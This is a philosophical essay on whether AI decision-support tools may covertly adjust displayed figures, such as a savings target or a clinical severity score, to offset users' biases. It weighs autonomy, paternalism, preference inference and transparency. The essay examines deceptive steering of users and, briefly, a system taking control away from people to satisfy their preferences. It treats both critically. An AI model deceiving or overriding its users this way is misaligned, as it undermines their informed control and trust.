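### Independence, options and other people

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes the autonomous person as part author of their own life and sets three conditions for autonomy. The person needs adequate mental abilities, including the ability to plan. They need an adequate range of options, so a man trapped in a pit who can only decide when to eat and scratch himself isn't autonomous. They also need independence, which is freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but distorts how they reach decisions or form preferences.

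Both savers can pay in any amount they like, and nobody is interfering with them before the app compensates. Ana's choice of £300 therefore meets Raz's conditions as easily as Ben's does, unless favouring the present counts as a lack of mental ability, a standard most people would fail. When the app displays £500, both keep all their options but lose their independence. Ana's choice therefore fails Frankfurt's test before the adjustment and Raz's afterwards.

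Relational accounts add the social conditions under which people come to govern themselves. Catriona Mackenzie (2014) divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to live as one chooses, and self-governance is having the skills to make choices that express who one is. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to make those choices and to answer for them, which is hard for someone whom other people don't treat that way. On this view, Ana's main problem might be a lack of opportunity rather than her bias. If she earns so little that £100 a month determines whether she can heat her flat, no displayed figure will give her more opportunity. Compensation also treats both savers as people to work around rather than talk to, and if they discovered it, they might reasonably trust their own judgement less.

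Bonicalzi and colleagues describe another family of views, on which people act autonomously when they respond to the reasons that objectively bear on their choice. By this standard, Ben may be less autonomous than Ana, because she has the right aim but slips in pursuing it, while he sees no reason to provide for himself at 80. That is hard to accept as a judgment about autonomy, because it comes close to making autonomy depend on agreeing with the rest of us.

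### Sovereignty and non-alienation

The philosopher David Enoch thinks the word "autonomy" is used for two different values. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), he imagines being on a diet that matters deeply to him, for the sake of his health and the people he loves, and giving in to a fancy dessert. Nobody forced him, but his choice conflicts with his own deep commitments, so it lacks the value he calls non-alienation. If his son then takes the dessert away, Enoch's life goes more as he deeply wants it to, but he loses what he calls sovereignty, because he no longer has the final say over what he eats.

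In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) gives a case in which only sovereignty is at stake. His daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. He has heard her reasons and still wants it. None of his deep commitments depends on how salty his dinner is, but the decision is his to make, so her refusal offends against his autonomy.

Ana's choice of £300 shows sovereignty without non-alienation, as in the dessert example, whereas Ben's shows both. After the system compensates for their biases, Ana's savings fit her commitments and Ben's no longer fit his. Both still set the amount themselves, so they formally keep the final say. But Enoch lists being misled about a decision or its alternatives among the clearest ways of compromising someone's autonomy. That loss most naturally counts as a loss of sovereignty, because a person who relies on a false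 figure has less control over what they are deciding.

Enoch's distinction helps to explain why the other accounts disagree. Frankfurt's test, like non-alienation, concerns how well a choice fits the person who makes it, and Ana and Ben differ in that respect. Raz's independence condition concerns what other people do to the chooser, and the app does the same thing to both. Someone who cares only about fit will think that compensating for Ana's bias serves her autonomy, while someone who cares only about interference will see no relevant difference between her and Ben.

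### The restoration argument

Ana's case suggests an argument in favour of compensation:

1. A choice caused by a bias that the person disowns is not fully autonomous.
2. Compensation removes the bias's effect.
3. So compensation does not infringe autonomy, and may restore it.

The argument doesn't apply to Ben, who disowns nothing. For Ana, premise 1 is plausible as long as autonomy comes in degrees, as Enoch and many others think. The premise means only that her £300 falls short of full autonomy, not that she has ceased to govern herself.

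Premise 2 is true of the amount she saves but not of how she arrives at it. She still takes £100 off, but now from a false figure. In a month when she resists the temptation and follows the display, she saves £100 too much.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Removing one defect from a choice can introduce another, so the argument also needs the premise that compensating for a bias doesn't damage autonomy in some other way. The three main objections are all reasons to doubt that premise.

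#### The right to decide badly

Ana may be entitled to make her own mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ideal autonomy, which few people if any achieve, from basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from paternalism. If this protection covered only flawless choices, nobody would have it. Ana's habit shows that she falls short of the ideal, but it doesn't give the app's developer authority over her savings.

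A defender of compensation can reply that correcting a slip is different from overruling a decision. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have made a mistake in her score, and he thinks there is a case that correcting it respects her sovereignty as well as her deep commitments. On this view, £300 is a slip because Ana meant to pay what her retirement requires.

But Enoch adds that if the composer insists that the note is right, nobody can claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. The comparison therefore works only while Ana has not insisted, and she has no occasion to insist because she doesn't know that the app has changed anything. An editor who marks the correction in the score leaves the composer free to object. Enoch also denies that the consent someone would have given can satisfy a concern for sovereignty, which matters for any defence of keeping the adjustment secret.

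#### A better result without better self-government

The most probing objection comes from Enoch's 2024 paper. He imagines that he keeps kosher but sometimes struggles to resist bacon. The owner of his cafeteria puts the bacon away from eye level to discourage him from taking it. Enoch can still take it without any added burden, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he stays true to his commitments, so he is not alienated. Yet the owner still seems not to treat him as one autonomous person should treat another.

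Enoch explains what is missing with an idea from the theory of knowledge. A skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke has skill and success, but the full achievement is to hit it because of the skill. In the same way, full autonomy means living by one's commitments because one had the say. If Enoch resisted the bacon unaided, "it was his choice, and he keeps kosher" is a good explanation of why he didn't take it. If the placing of the dishes played a large part, a good explanation has to mention the owner. Likewise, a good explanation of why Ana saved enough has to mention the extra £100 on her screen.

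One reply is that outside causes influence every choice, and that someone has to put the bacon somewhere. Enoch accepts this and says that a kind word from a colleague or the temperature of the room may also help a person resist, so his "because" depends on what best explains the choice, not on causes alone. The best explanation varies with the context, so the test is somewhat flexible.

The point about cafeterias does not carry over to the savings app, because a shelf has no neutral place for bacon, while the app has a neutral thing to display, its own estimate. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) doubts that steering is inevitable even where no such baseline exists. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner, and choices can likewise have a setting that nobody designed to produce a result.

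A better reply is that the objection rests on the wrong comparison. Without the extra £100, Ana would have decided for herself and saved too little. Her savings would not have fitted her commitments, so there would have been no fit for her sovereignty to explain. By Enoch's own components, she would lose nothing from truthful steering in such a month and would gain a choice that suits her. She would lose something only in months when she would have chosen well on her own. The objection is therefore weaker the more reliably a user errs. Enoch leaves open whether any given nudge is wrong.

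This reply would work as a defence of a truthful nudge, such as the app's default contribution of £400, but not of the false figure. Enoch deliberately chose open and truthful nudges to show that something is wrong even with those. Displaying £500 has whatever fault they have, and it also deceives Ana.

#### Whose act is it?

It may also seem that Ana cannot govern herself through something the app does. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch, who see something paternalistic, and not merely kind, in designing policies that use people's psychological foibles to benefit them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that the problem can arise even when people reason well, because designers can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. The app relies on both a foible and good reasoning: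 Ana's habit of taking £100 off and her sensible practice of starting from the estimate.

The reply is that self-government has never required doing everything alone. A short-sighted driver relies on an optician's work to read the road signs, but she is still the one driving. On relational accounts, other people's support is even part of what makes someone autonomous. But the driver knows that she is wearing glasses and can take them off, whereas Ana has no part in the app's correction. If she had asked the app to add £100 because she knew her own weakness, the correction would be her act as much as the app's.

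It also matters how much of someone's life such help covers. Enoch imagines a person who brings up holidays only after a good dinner, when their partner is more likely to give way. One such evening may be trivial, but a relationship in which almost every conversation went like that would plainly lack respect. Koralus makes a similar point about AI systems that frame more and more of people's choices. He warns of an "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that determine where people end up are less and less their own. Adjusting one pension figure does not do that to Ana, but if the restoration argument worked, it would apply equally to every other choice in which she has a bias she would disown.

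Compensation can bring Ana's savings back into line with her commitments, which is a real gain in one kind of autonomy. But it also infringes her autonomy when it relies on a false figure, so the argument only partly succeeds.

### Paternalism about means and about ends

In *Government Paternalism* (2015), Julian Le Grand and Bill New call an intervention paternalistic if it aims to correct a failure in someone's judgement for that person's own good. Paternalism about means corrects how people pursue the ends they already have, while paternalism about ends replaces those ends. Le Grand and New defend only paternalism about means. They think people are the proper judges of their own ends but reason badly about means, for reasons such as weak willpower, inexperience or trouble with technical questions. Thaler and Sunstein, quoted in *Autonomy of the Nudged*, claim a similar limit for nudges,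 which should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

Under this division, showing Ana £500 is paternalism about means, because she wants the retirement that £400 buys. Showing it to Ben is paternalism about ends, because it makes him provide for an old age he cares about less than the developer does. The app does the same thing in both cases, based on the same £100 gap, so a developer who means to stay on the permissible side of the line could cross it without realising.

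The philosopher Sarah Conly also defends paternalism about means, but allows much stronger methods. *Against Autonomy* (2013) argues that people defeat their own ends so predictably that the state may sometimes force them to do better, for instance by banning cigarettes. Conly requires that the behaviour really conflict with the person's long-term ends, that the measure work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that no more efficient measure be available.

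Conly's case for bans doesn't depend on the restoration argument. Supporters of that argument claim that compensation doesn't reduce Ana's autonomy, whereas Conly accepts that a ban does reduce autonomy and thinks the loss is worth it. Someone who rejects the restoration argument can therefore still defend compensation on Conly's grounds.

Ana's case seems to meet Conly's first condition, and it may meet the next two. The last is harder to meet because a message telling Ana about her habit might work as well as the false figure and do less damage than the figure would if she discovered it. Ana also can't object to an extra £100 that she doesn't know about, whereas smokers know about a ban and can campaign against it. Conly's reasoning supports compulsory pension contributions more directly than it supports secret adjustments.

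The line between means and ends is also less clear than these cases suggest. Suppose one of Ana's ends is to run her finances on true information. The false figure then serves one of her ends by defeating another, and somebody has to decide which matters more to her. If the developer decides, paternalism about means becomes a judgement about her ends. This may be part of why, as Enoch observes, nudges seem troubling even to someone who admits he is weak-willed and agrees that the salad is better for him than the fries.

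### Skill and values over time

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines how repeated use of decision support affects a person's autonomy within a domain, such as diagnosis or financial advice, rather than whether a single adjusted choice is autonomous. It divides this domain-specific autonomy into skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements in the domain) and authentic value-formation (the ability to form values there that are genuinely one's own). A person can lose either in one domain and remain autonomous in others.

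Competence includes knowing when to doubt a result. Radiologists learn to recognise the known ways an MRI machine can fail, but most AI systems give no comparable warning. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this undermines metacognition, a person's ability to monitor their own thinking. Without such warnings, users feel sure when they should hesitate, or distrust advice they should take.

Compensation would make this worse. Each time the clinician treats a patient whose score is displayed as 9, her recovery seems to confirm his way of reading scores, which is off by 2 points. If he moves to a hospital whose software displays the true scores, he will again send patients at 7 home, more confident than before. Ana is in the same position when she reads in her yearly statement that she is on track.

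People can also lose skills when they rely on AI. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided. They also cite work in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after using AI systems. In another study, students reviewing classmates' work wrote shorter and more generic comments after they lost access to an AI assistant. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this may not be deskilling, since the study did not follow students over the long term. The assistant may simply have improved the students' comments while they had it.

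None of these studies tested compensation, and its effect on skill could differ. Ordinary decision support takes over work that people used to do, whereas compensation leaves the clinician reading every case. He may therefore keep the skills he has, but because compensation removes the bad results he could have learned from, he may not learn that he needs a new one.

Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of skill matters. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, but few regret it, since people can now do more of what they want to do. Ana might feel the same about getting worse at judging pension contributions. The comparison is weaker for the clinician, because calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and serious calculator failures are easier to spot.

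The harm to values is harder to detect. Like Christman, Buijsman and colleagues take a historical view of authenticity. They propose, as a minimum condition, that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise they could not judge whether it fits who they are.

They cite two experiments to show that AI systems can cause changes that people don't notice. In one, participants classified medical images with help from a biased system, and kept making errors in the direction of its bias after the researchers took the system away. In the other, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, compared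 with 30% when it went against it.

Both experiments measured effects soon after use, so the claim that such shifts build up over years is a prediction. The image study also concerned errors, not values. If the prediction is right, Ben might come to think of £400 as the carefree amount after ten years of paying it while believing that it was £100 less than the app advised. He would then have moved towards the developer's view of old age without ever considering it.

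Buijsman and colleagues recommend several remedies. Systems can warn users when a case is unlike the system's training data. Organisations can give people and machines separate tasks, as in a Swedish breast-screening study in which an AI system replaced one of two radiologists. The system and the remaining radiologist read the images independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. This arrangement detected more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. Professionals can also work without the system at regular intervals, as pilots do in training. Designers can protect values by adding "positive friction", small interruptions that make users stop and reflect. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings and the friction still need testing.

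They add that institutions can take away a user's autonomy even when the software does not. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction, labels doctors overprescribers if they prescribe more than it advises, and those doctors may lose their licences. Covert compensation could create similar pressure. A clinician who declines to treat a patient whose true score is 7 has made a borderline decision, but if the screen showed 9, the hospital's records will make him look reckless.

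Their last proposal is for systems that adapt to each user's values, so that the system changes rather than the person. This also adjusts to the user, but in the opposite direction from compensation. For Ben, the app could ask how much he cares about his later years, repeat the calculation with his answer and show him the actual result, £300. If it made the same change for Ana without asking her, its advice would repeat her mistake.

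## Telling a bias from a value

A system that compensates for a user's bias has to identify which part of the user's decision is the bias. When the savings app displays £400, Ana and Ben each pay in £300. Ana would disown the £100 gap if she found out about it and Ben would defend it, but the app's records don't include this difference. A developer who wants the app to treat them differently needs more information than their payments.

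### One choice, two explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can never distinguish a person's biases from their values. It describes a person by two things that nobody can observe directly. A reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation and so represents what the person wants. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's good reasoning and biases. Together they produce the person's policy, π = p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation. An observer who knows π has to infer both p and R from it.

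Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores what the person wants and always produces the policy, so that every possible goal fits the behaviour. Nobody thinks people are like that, but more plausible explanations have the same problem. If a planner and a goal fit someone's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the opposite goal, because the two reversals cancel out.

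Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. If the odds are the better guide, her call is consistent both with wanting to win and reasoning well and with wanting to lose and reasoning badly.

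The clinician's decisions are just as ambiguous. He treats patients in one group only when the screen shows 8 or more. He may want to treat everyone at 6 or above but read these patients as 2 points less ill than they are. Or he may read the screen accurately and want to treat this group only at 8 or above. Both explanations predict the same decision for every patient, so a longer record of his decisions would not help distinguish them.

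Testing the compensation would not help tell a bias from a value either. If the system displays a true 7 as 9, the clinician treats the patient under either explanation, so a developer who sees that the adjustment works has no evidence that it corrected a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar error in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

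Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal, and they find that it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds almost nothing to the program, and the explanation that a person wants exactly what they do, whatever they do, is among the shortest. A realistic explanation must include details such as how strongly anchoring affects someone and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are longer, but they do not prove it. Their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

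Biases may still be knowable. People constantly judge each other to be irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In the clinician's case, it would be enough to assume that doctors want equally ill patients treated equally, or that he means it when he says he accepts the threshold of 6. These assumptions are reasonable, but under covert compensation the developer makes them on the clinician's behalf.

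A better test would be to ask the clinician to write down his own estimate of each patient's severity before he decides whether to treat. If he writes 5 for a patient whose displayed score is 7, he is misreading the patient. If he writes 7 and still decides not to treat, he has a different threshold for treatment. This test also assumes that he writes what he thinks, which is easier to defend than a guess about his goals.

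### Inferring goals and errors together

Programs that infer what people want usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips. If someone smokes every day but wishes they could stop, such a program would infer that they value smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early attempt to do better by inferring people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their bias towards the present.

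They modelled this bias as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes.

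Evans and colleagues applied their model to a simulated person choosing where to eat. In three episodes, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a long route that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without the bias infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because someone who knows they are easily tempted might take such a detour. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to be strong evidence.

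Their other experiments show how much a diagnosis depends on background information. In one, participants had seen the person choose the café before and knew the person had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation of a walk that ended at the doughnut shop. In another, participants lacked this background and more often explained the behaviour by false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop.

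Evans and colleagues' model can choose only from the explanations they gave it. If a person had another systematic bias, the model could attribute the resulting behaviour to a preference. Evans and colleagues also tested the model against human judgements, which may be wrong in the same way, and they call for a better standard. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a later method that starts by assuming a person is roughly rational and then adjusts to their systematic errors. It is more flexible, but it still depends on that assumption.

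The savings app could look for the reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts. Suppose it asks Ana in January how much she wants to save in December. If she says £400 but then saves only £300, temptation is a plausible explanation. Ben would probably say £300 in January and save that amount in December.

But a reversal doesn't show which choice to respect. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests judging people's welfare by their earlier preferences if temptation caused the change, and by their later ones if new circumstances, such as illness or parenthood, caused it. If Ana had a baby in the autumn, she may now want to pay £300 in December, and the app would need information about the baby to get this right.

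Even correctly identifying a user's bias would not settle what the system may do about it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system built to satisfy an irrational person's preferences could often do so better by taking control away from that person. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include anything like self-determination.

### The dispute over purified preferences

Economists have the same problem when they try to measure whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but those choices are often inconsistent. Many behavioural economists respond by "purifying" preferences, which means trying to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control.

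In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that trying to recover a person's pure preferences treats the person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent, so there may be no pure preferences to recover.

In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

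Removing every flaw in someone's reasoning might not help to tell a bias from a value. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria, and then imagine him with perfect information, intelligence and willpower. This Joe knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how the fruit would affect his health, but he cares about both, and there may be no formula for weighing them. If so, he can still choose whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning.

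The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that Joe's regret also depends on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had been unable to buy it, he might have regretted the fruit while in the cafeteria. If we ask him which regret reflects his true self, his answer may also depend on where he is.

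*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, however the person arrived at them. Purified preferences are the ones a person would have if their attitudes were consistent. This account doesn't assume an inner agent, but consistency doesn't determine which attitude should change. The students could become consistent by valuing the mug at $3.12, at $7.12 or at anything in between.

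Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product and a customer picks a more expensive tariff, the customer has made an error, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what the customer thinks. A clinician who accepts the threshold of 6 but misreads the score makes a similar mistake, so their critique does little to undermine compensating for his error.

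Ana's case is more like Joe's. She might disown her habit when she thinks about retirement and defend it when a friend invites her on holiday. The app's developer could still pick one of these attitudes for a calculation, which Infante and colleagues call regularising the data. They don't object to this as long as nobody claims to have found the person's hidden preferences. But a developer who accepts that limit cannot defend the £500 display by saying it gives Ana what she really wants.

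### Asking the user

An alternative is to show people their inconsistencies and ask which choice they stand by. According to Infante and colleagues, the economist Han Bleichrodt and his co-authors recommend such interviews for professionals who must later choose on a client's behalf.

Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, made two choices that contradicted his own theory. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people make the same two choices. Under his theory, if u is the value of a prize and nothing has a value of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11u($500,000) is greater than 0.10u($2,500,000), and the second implies that it is smaller.

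Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that, in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. After thinking about the other 11, he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his reflections led to the only correct answer. He could also have become consistent by reversing his first choice.

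Evidence also suggests that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to this problem after the researchers argued with them. They also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. A clinician with an unconscious prejudice will sincerely deny it, so his severity estimates would be more useful than his opinion of himself.

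Asking still has an advantage even when people do not know themselves well. If Ana has no settled preference between spending and saving, somebody has to resolve the conflict, and she has a better claim to do so than the developer. The app could ask her at different times and correct her payments only if her answer stays the same.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The clinician's case shows how confident a developer would have to be before compensating for a bias. If the system reports honestly, a biased clinician wrongly leaves patients at 6 and 7 untreated, while an unbiased clinician makes no mistakes. If the system adds 2 points, the biased clinician makes no mistakes, but the unbiased one sees patients at 4 and 5 as 6 and 7 and treats them needlessly.

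Suppose that all severities are equally common, that a missed treatment is w times as bad as a needless one, and that a share b of clinicians are biased. For every set of patients with one at each severity, the average cost of honest reporting is 2wb and the average cost of compensation is 2(1 − b). Compensation is better only if

b > 1/(1 + w).

If a missed treatment and a needless one are equally bad, more than 50% of clinicians have to be biased. If a missed treatment is 4 times as bad as a needless one, the share has to exceed 20%. For a risky operation where a needless treatment is 4 times as bad as a missed one, the share has to exceed 80%.

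A developer unsure about b might add 1 point instead of 2. The biased clinician would then miss only the patient at 6, and the unbiased clinician would needlessly treat only the patient at 5. The average harm is wb + (1 − b), halfway between the averages for honest reporting and for adding 2 points, so adding 1 point is never better than both if harm doesn't depend on how far a patient is from the threshold. It can be better than both if mistakes do more harm the further a patient is from the threshold. Suppose half of clinicians are biased, needlessly treating a patient at 5 or missing one at 6 does 1 unit of harm, and needlessly treating a patient at 4 or missing one at 7 does 2 units. The average harm is then 1.5 units for honest reporting and for adding 2 points, and 1 unit for adding 1 point.

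The same formula applies when the developer may be wrong about why a clinician refuses to treat some patients. Suppose he treats this group only at 8 or above because he correctly believes that the treatment works less well for them. If the system adds 2 points to their scores, he will needlessly treat patients at 6 and 7. Compensation is worthwhile only if the probability that his pattern is an error, rather than a result of knowledge the developer lacks, exceeds 1/(1 + w). The developer can learn whether he has the pattern by observing more of his decisions, but not the reason for it.

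These calculations count only the effects on patients. If misleading a clinician is bad in itself, the required share of biased clinicians is higher. Suppose misleading a clinician throughout one set of patients is as bad as one needless treatment. With w = 4, compensation then requires that more than 30% of clinicians be biased, rather than more than 20%.

### Evidence about a person and evidence about a group

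Suppose a survey finds that 30% of a hospital's clinicians undertreat this group, and w is 4. Adding 2 points to the scores shown to every clinician passes the original test. If 100 clinicians each see one patient at every severity, the policy prevents 60 missed treatments and causes 140 needless ones. The benefit outweighs the harm at these weights, but 70 clinicians who made no mistakes now receive false scores and overtreat their patients. The survey justifies the policy only on average, and it gives the developer no particular reason to distrust any one of the 70.

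Swaminathan and Danks give a set of conditions that they consider sufficient, though not necessary, for compensation to be permissible. One is good evidence that the user's own values harm someone. The clinician's past decisions are a better source of such evidence than the survey, although even one decision can be enough to pass the break-even test. Suppose that 10% of clinicians are biased, that a biased clinician refuses to treat 80% of this group's patients at 6 or 7, and that an unbiased one refuses 20%. Each refusal then multiplies the odds of bias by 4. A single refusal raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. That exceeds the 20% needed when w is 4, although more than two thirds of clinicians with this record are unbiased. Three refusals in a row raise the probability to 88%, provided that they don't share some other cause, such as a shortage of beds.

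The developer would also need to check how often the clinician refuses treatment to equally ill patients from other groups. If he refuses them just as often, he may be cautious about treatment in general rather than prejudiced. To find out why he refuses, the developer could use the clinician's severity estimates and what he says about the threshold for treatment. The outcomes of the patients he sends home would help show whether he had information the system lacked. If they deteriorate while similar patients recover with treatment, his decisions were bad for them, whether he misread their symptoms or deliberately applied a different threshold.

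The evidence can also go out of date. If the clinician overcomes his bias while the system is still adding 2 points, he will start treating patients at 4 and 5. The system could infer from this that he has changed, but only after some of those patients have had unnecessary treatment.

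## Users who do not know about the adjustment

Suppose the developer has identified the clinician's bias correctly. The clinician judges one group of patients to be 2 points less ill than they are, and he would disown the habit if he knew of it. The system now adds 2 points to those patients' scores. Whether this wrongs him depends partly on how much he knows about the adjustment.

### Three levels of awareness

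At the lowest level, the clinician doesn't know about the adjustment and assumes that the screen shows the system's actual estimates. At the next, he knows that hospital policy allows the software to change scores to offset the reader's habits, but he can't tell which scores it has changed. At the highest, every changed score is marked, and he can restore the original with one click.

The philosopher Luc Bovens draws a similar distinction for government nudges in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008). He imagines a government that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme to improve viewers' diets. If the government announces that it uses such pictures, it achieves what Bovens calls type interference transparency, since people know what kind of influence to expect. But it lacks token interference transparency, which concerns each single use, because no viewer could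 notice a particular picture. In a cafeteria, by contrast, anyone who looks can see that the fruit is in front. Bovens thinks it is enough that a watchful person could recognise each nudge and protest, and he doesn't ask for a sign explaining why the fruit is there.

The raised score fails this test. A 9 that began as a 7 looks like any other 9, and the clinician would need the software's logs or a colleague's screen to discover the change. A treatment order that arrives already ticked does better because he can see the tick. But *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* proposes a stricter standard, under which the people affected must be able to infer who is influencing them, with what intention and by what means. The tick shows the clinician the means, but not that somebody is correcting for his record with this group.

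De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can be able to resist an influence without being able to see it. The clinician, for example, can send home a patient displayed as 9 as easily as any other patient. A developer who points out that the clinician can always overrule the system has shown that the clinician still has options, but not that he knows what he is overruling.

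### The case for secrecy

The best case for keeping the clinician at the lowest level is that it serves his own aims. He accepts the threshold of 6 and wants to treat equally ill patients equally. With the extra 2 points, he treats the patient at 7, as he would agree he should. He keeps every option he had, and his impression of her severity is now correct. The developer isn't exploiting him for profit, and hides the adjustment because it would stop working if he knew about it, not for convenience.

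This argument assumes that telling the clinician about the adjustment would spoil its benefit, since otherwise there would be no need for secrecy. It also assumes that he loses little by not knowing, because the benefit might not justify a larger loss.

### When disclosure undoes the adjustment

If a friend is always ten minutes late, you can tell him that the 9:00 train leaves at 8:50, and he will catch it. Once he learns that you do this, he will add the ten minutes back and miss the next train.

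The clinician can do the same. If he knows that the system has added 2 points, he subtracts them from the displayed 9 and correctly infers that the system's estimate is 7. He then reads 7 as 5, as he always has. Adding more points would not help, because if he knows that the system has added a points to a severity of s, his impression is s + a − a − 2, which is s − 2 for any a.

The result is different if he also accepts the reason for the adjustment. The table shows what happens with the patient at 7.

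| What the clinician knows | Display | What he takes the estimate to be | His impression of the patient | Does he treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the report is honest | 7 | 7 | 5 | No |
| Nothing, and the system adds 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 | Yes |
| That the system adds 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 | No |
| That the system adds 2, and that he reads this group 2 too low | 9 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Only that he reads this group 2 too low | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes |

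In the last two rows he corrects himself, and the display makes no difference. Fully disclosing a false score therefore either cancels its effect or makes the score unnecessary.

A less obvious drawback of announcing only the general policy is that a clinician may discount his scores and leave some patients untreated. Suppose he knows that the system adds 2 points for some doctors and thinks he is one of them with probability q. He might sensibly subtract 2q from each displayed score, since that is the average amount by which he would expect it to exceed the estimate. The patient at 7, displayed as 9, now gives him an impression of 7 − 2q, so he treats her only if q is at most 0.5. The patient at 6, displayed as 8, gives him an impression of 6 − 2q, so he leaves her untreated if he has even a slight suspicion that his scores are adjusted.

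An unbiased colleague hears the same announcement. The system has never changed her scores, but she can't be sure of that, so she discounts them too. A patient whose unadjusted score is 6 now looks to her slightly below the threshold, and she sends him home when she would have treated him the day before. Real doctors don't subtract fractions of a point, but they may well trust unadjusted scores less once they know that some scores are false.

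All of this applies to adjustments that work because the user believes them. A pre-ticked box works differently, perhaps because unticking it takes effort or because people read the tick as a recommendation, and it can still influence users who know why it is ticked. Bovens expects even these devices to lose some of their power when people know about them. He thinks the same of tricks people play on themselves, such as rearranging their own fridge, which work best if they can forget having done it.

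### What happened when researchers told people

Experiments on defaults give limited support to Bovens's expectation. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had a default answer. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

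Hendrik Bruns and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could contribute money to reducing carbon emissions (*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, 2018). A default amount raised contributions. Telling participants about the default's possible influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly change its effect.

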